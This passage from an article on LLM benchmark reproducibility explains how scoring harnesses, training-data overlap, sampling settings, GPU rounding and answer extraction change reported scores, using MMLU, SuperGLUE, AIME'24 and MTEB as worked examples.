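The choice of method changes Gemma's score by 20 points but barely changes Mistral's, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found that first-token scores misrepresent the written answers of instruction-tuned models, and that these scores are more sensitive to the prompt's format.

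### One model, three harnesses

The best-known case of harness disagreement began with Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked downloadable models. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs on the same models and questions: the original MMLU code, which Meta had adapted; Stanford's HELM; and the EleutherAI harness, which the leaderboard used.

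| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original code and trails it by 3.9 with the EleutherAI harness. As Hugging Face pointed out, someone who had retrained LLaMA-65B perfectly could have scored 48.8 with the harness and concluded that the training had failed.

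All three programs showed the model five worked examples and then a question with four lettered options. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. HELM required the model to generate the right letter. The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it. For an answer made of tokens $t_1$ to $t_k$, it added up the logarithms:

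$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

This sum favours short answers. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.25. A six-token answer with 0.7 per token has only 0.12, although each of its tokens is more likely. Dividing the sum by the answer's length gives the six-token answer the higher score. EleutherAI's tutorial says the harness reports accuracy both with and without a length correction for multiple-choice tasks, so a single run produces two numbers that a paper could report as its accuracy.

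The scoring rule is the most likely cause of the 15-point gap, but the prompts also differed. The EleutherAI prompt left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:".

Scoring whole answers also helped the weakest models, such as GPT-NeoX-20B, which under the other two rules scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Biderman and colleagues found a similar pattern on ARC, a set of school science questions. The harness can either prompt with only the question and compare the probabilities of the full answers, or list lettered options in the prompt and compare the letters. Switching from full answers to letters raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7 to 81.3 and lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0 to 26.6. Biderman and colleagues believe that the developers of the Mistral and Llama models used the lettered style for their published ARC scores without documenting it.

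### What the harnesses have fixed

EleutherAI's harness soon adopted a scoring method like that of the original MMLU code, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard. Later changes made undocumented differences easier to avoid. A single configuration file now contains a task's prompt and scoring settings, so a researcher can share it along with the library version. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* describes a setting that determines whether the harness compares probabilities or generates text. Each task can also have a version number, which its maintainers are supposed to raise after any change that affects scores.

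The harness can save every output, so others can check the answer extraction without rerunning the model. It also reports a standard error by default, but this covers only variation from the choice of questions, not from changes in the prompt or between runs, so two scores can differ by far more than their standard errors account for.

Developers also don't have to use a common harness's defaults. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes developers for reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts, and gives Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example. HELM uses the same simple prompts for all models and publishes them with the models' predictions.

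As in GLUE papers, the score depends on how results are averaged. MMLU's official score averages over all questions, but averaging the 57 subject scores instead changes the result by several points, according to Biderman and colleagues. A fixed format also lets people train models to fit it. Biderman and colleagues report that some users fine-tuned models to match details of the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, such as its separator tokens.

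### SuperGLUE in the training data

Researchers usually prompt a model with SuperGLUE to find out what it can do without training on the tasks, which makes sense only if the model hasn't already trained on them. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe a 130-billion-parameter model whose pretraining text included the training sets of most SuperGLUE tasks. These were among 74 labelled datasets, rewritten as prompts, that made up about 5 percent of that text.

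Zeng and colleagues therefore warn readers not to compare the model's SuperGLUE scores with those of other models. The model had seen labelled examples, so the scores don't measure performance without training on the tasks, but they don't come from ordinary fine-tuning either. The warning may be too mild, because the text says that seven of the eight training sets were included, all except ReCoRD, but the appendix also lists ReCoRD.

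Part of the overlap was accidental. Zeng and colleagues had meant to exclude the datasets that the developers of T0, an earlier model, had reserved for testing, but included them and corrected this after about 23,000 training steps.

GLM-130B's results on GLUE suggest how much such training can help, even on a task it doesn't include. On MNLI, the median score over 15 prompts was 85.7 for GLM-130B, 36.0 for OPT-175B and 35.5 for BLOOM-176B. Guessing among MNLI's three labels would score about 33. The list of training datasets includes RTE, CB and another inference dataset, but not MNLI. The models differ in other ways too, so the extra training may not explain the whole gap.

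The comparison also includes MRPC, on which GLM-130B scored 87.3 and OPT-175B scored 44.6. Zeng and colleagues describe all the datasets in this comparison as unseen, but their list of training data includes MRPC.

Training a model on a task's training set is less serious than training it on the answers to the development or test questions. It is more like starting fine-tuning from an MNLI model, which raised RTE scores by 12 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. However, researchers can choose whether to start from an MNLI model, but they can't remove what GLM-130B has already learned.

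Zeng and colleagues also tuned a small number of parameters on each SuperGLUE task. GLM-130B's eight scores average 91.1, but they appear to come from the development sets, and the average uses only F1 for MultiRC. It is therefore not directly comparable to the 91.3 that put Vega v2 at the top of the leaderboard. Both differences had already confused people comparing BERT models.

### Reasoning models and tests with 30 questions

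Many current evaluations use reasoning models, which write out a long solution before answering. These models usually sample their tokens at random. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures make less likely tokens more common. A second setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. The random seed determines which tokens the model samples, so it matters again even without training.

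In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics tests. Changing the seed had the largest effect on AIME'24, a school competition with 30 questions, where a single answer is worth 3.3 points. Its scores are coarser than even those on the CB development set, which has 56 examples.

They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure is probably the range from the lowest score to the highest. With 30 questions answered independently, random sampling can't produce a standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In the main results table, the standard deviations on AIME'24 are mostly between 3 and 8 points and never exceed 8.9. Deviations of this size still make comparing single runs nearly useless.

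The sampling settings had effects of a similar size. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Developers of the open models in the survey used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and averaged their reported scores over 1 to 64 runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests at least ten times and tuning the temperature and top-p separately for each model, so that a setting that suits one model doesn't put another at a disadvantage. However, if researchers choose the temperature using the same questions they report scores on, they reintroduce the selection bias that Chen and colleagues measured on RTE.

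The same models also scored differently on different machines. Across five computing clusters, average scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Some of this variation must be chance. If each average covers ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five averages will typically differ by 4.4 points even on identical machines.

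The evidence on harnesses is weaker still. With three seeds per model, one model scored 26.6 in both harnesses tested, while the second scored 22.2 in one and 17.7 in the other. The paper describes such differences as generally one or two points, which doesn't fit the second model. But that model's 4.5-point gap is the difference between 20 and 16 correct answers out of 90, which chance could easily explain.

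### Different answers at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes random sampling but doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24, in points, for three number formats.

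| Model | BF16 (16 bits) | FP16 (16 bits) | FP32 (32 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract is a standard deviation, not the difference between the best and worst set-ups, which must be much larger. For 12 scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15, the highest and lowest must be at least 17.5 points apart. On a 30-question test, where each question is worth about 3.3 points, that means a difference of at least six questions, or 20 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04.

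The cause is rounding, as in training, but here it can change an answer directly. In BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. The number of GPUs and the batch size can change the order of such additions.

These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "have" had a probability of 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. In another run on the same question, "have" had 43.91 percent and "know" 49.75 percent. Once the model picks a different word, everything after it can change. The first two models in the table varied most. They are reasoning models, and their long solutions contain many such near-ties.

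A person using an online service can't control the batch size. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a server often processes several users' requests together, so one person's answer can depend on how many others are using the service. Providers may also update a model without changing its name.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. This makes rounding differences too small to change most answers, but the order of additions still depends on the GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps this order fixed. The method gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It covers only the model's linear layers, which do most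 of the arithmetic, so other parts could in principle still differ.

Cooper and colleagues also found differences caused by the prompt rather than by rounding. The Llama-3.2 prompt template inserts the current date, so when an evaluation continued past midnight, some GPUs received a different prompt from others. This alone made outputs differ on up to 37.6 percent of prompts in a comparison that would otherwise have shown no differences. Someone comparing GPUs could easily have attributed these differences to the hardware.

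Joshi and colleagues argue that identical outputs are the wrong goal, because a language model defines a range of possible answers and a single fixed answer hides how often it fails. This is a good argument against treating one greedy run as the model's true score. A standard deviation of 0 in FP32 means only that everyone gets the same number, which may still be a poor estimate of the model's ability. Identical outputs still help find errors, since they let a researcher rule out rounding when two programs disagree. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs where possible and using FP32 for a single greedy run.

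### When reruns disagree with the developers

If an independent score is lower than the developer's, the developer may have exaggerated, or the independent test may be faulty. The Open LLM Leaderboard's mathematics test, for example, was faulty. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that staff first noticed the problem because Alibaba's Qwen models scored much lower than Alibaba had reported.

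The test had 1,324 problems. Each prompt included five worked examples whose answers ended with a fixed sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." If a model introduced its answer in another way, the scoring program often failed to find the answer and marked it wrong. It also rejected 0.333333 when the expected answer was 1/3. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the user ChuckMcSneed had already asked about one of the results, because this model had scored far below its base model. The staff replied that correct answers in the wrong format didn't count.

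Hugging Face replaced the extraction program and rescored all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average. They more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek's, which usually put their answers in a box that the old program couldn't read. Some models rose by 200 places or more. The strict rule also tested the skill of following the examples, but the leaderboard presented the result as mathematical ability.

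Hochlehnert and colleagues found the opposite problem when they reran several small reasoning models under the same conditions. OpenRS's developers had used reinforcement learning to improve DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests. The table gives average scores over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
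| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the baseline | 28.7 (4.8) | 22.3 (5.2) |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 (6.0) | 21.3 (4.2) |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 (7.7) | 22.7 (5.6) |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 (4.6) | 24.7 (6.5) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 (4.3) | 27.0 (3.7) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 (6.6) | 30.3 (4.3) |

The largest OpenRS gain on AIME'24 is 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.9, so the reported improvement has disappeared. Something similar happened to the LoRA variants once researchers tuned the baseline properly.

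Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust progress over this baseline. That seems too harsh on FastCuRL, which gained 7.6 points on AIME'24 and 4.7 on AIME'25. The second gain is more than twice its standard error. Models fine-tuned on solutions written by stronger models kept large gains in the rerun. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5 on AIME'24, compared with 12.3 for the model it was built from.

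### How MTEB replaced self-reported scores

The leaderboard of MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, ranks embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It used to copy the scores that developers published on their models' Hugging Face pages. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes how the leaderboard stopped relying on developers' own numbers by moving to a central repository of results.

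MTEB's maintainers often couldn't match the reported scores until they added support for each model's settings. The E5 models, for example, expect "query:" before a search query and "passage:" before a text to be searched. Other models need a different prompt for each type of task, or a prompt before the query but not before the passage. The BGE models had scored much lower in MTEB's runs than their developers reported, and adding support for prefixes closed the gap.

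Some models also don't normalise their vectors (scale them all to length 1). Suppose a query has the vector (1, 0) and two passages have (0.9, 0.1) and (2, 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives the first passage a score of 0.9 and the second 2, so the second ranks higher. After normalisation, the scores are 0.99 and 0.71, so the first ranks higher. A harness that normalises when the developer didn't, or the reverse, can therefore change the search results without changing the model.

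The maintainers don't rerun every model for the central results. Developers and users submit many of the scores, and volunteers review them. Each submission must include a reference implementation of the model and record the versions of the model, data and MTEB software, so others can repeat the run. Chung and colleagues expect reruns to give identical results on different machines. This is optimistic given what Yuan and colleagues found, although embedding models don't generate long texts in which a small difference can grow.

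MTEB also shows how much of the benchmark a model has trained on. Its zero-shot score is

$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number of benchmark datasets used in training and $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number in the benchmark. By the same formula, GLM-130B's zero-shot score on SuperGLUE would be 12.5 percent if it trained on seven of the eight tasks, and zero if ReCoRD was included.

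The formula depends on developers disclosing their training data, and MTEB's first version of the rule discouraged them from doing so. By default, the leaderboard displayed only models with a zero-shot score of 100 percent or with unknown training data, so developers who had trained on even one benchmark dataset could keep their models visible only by leaving their training data undisclosed. After users objected, the maintainers replaced the rule with a less restrictive one that still shows the overlap.
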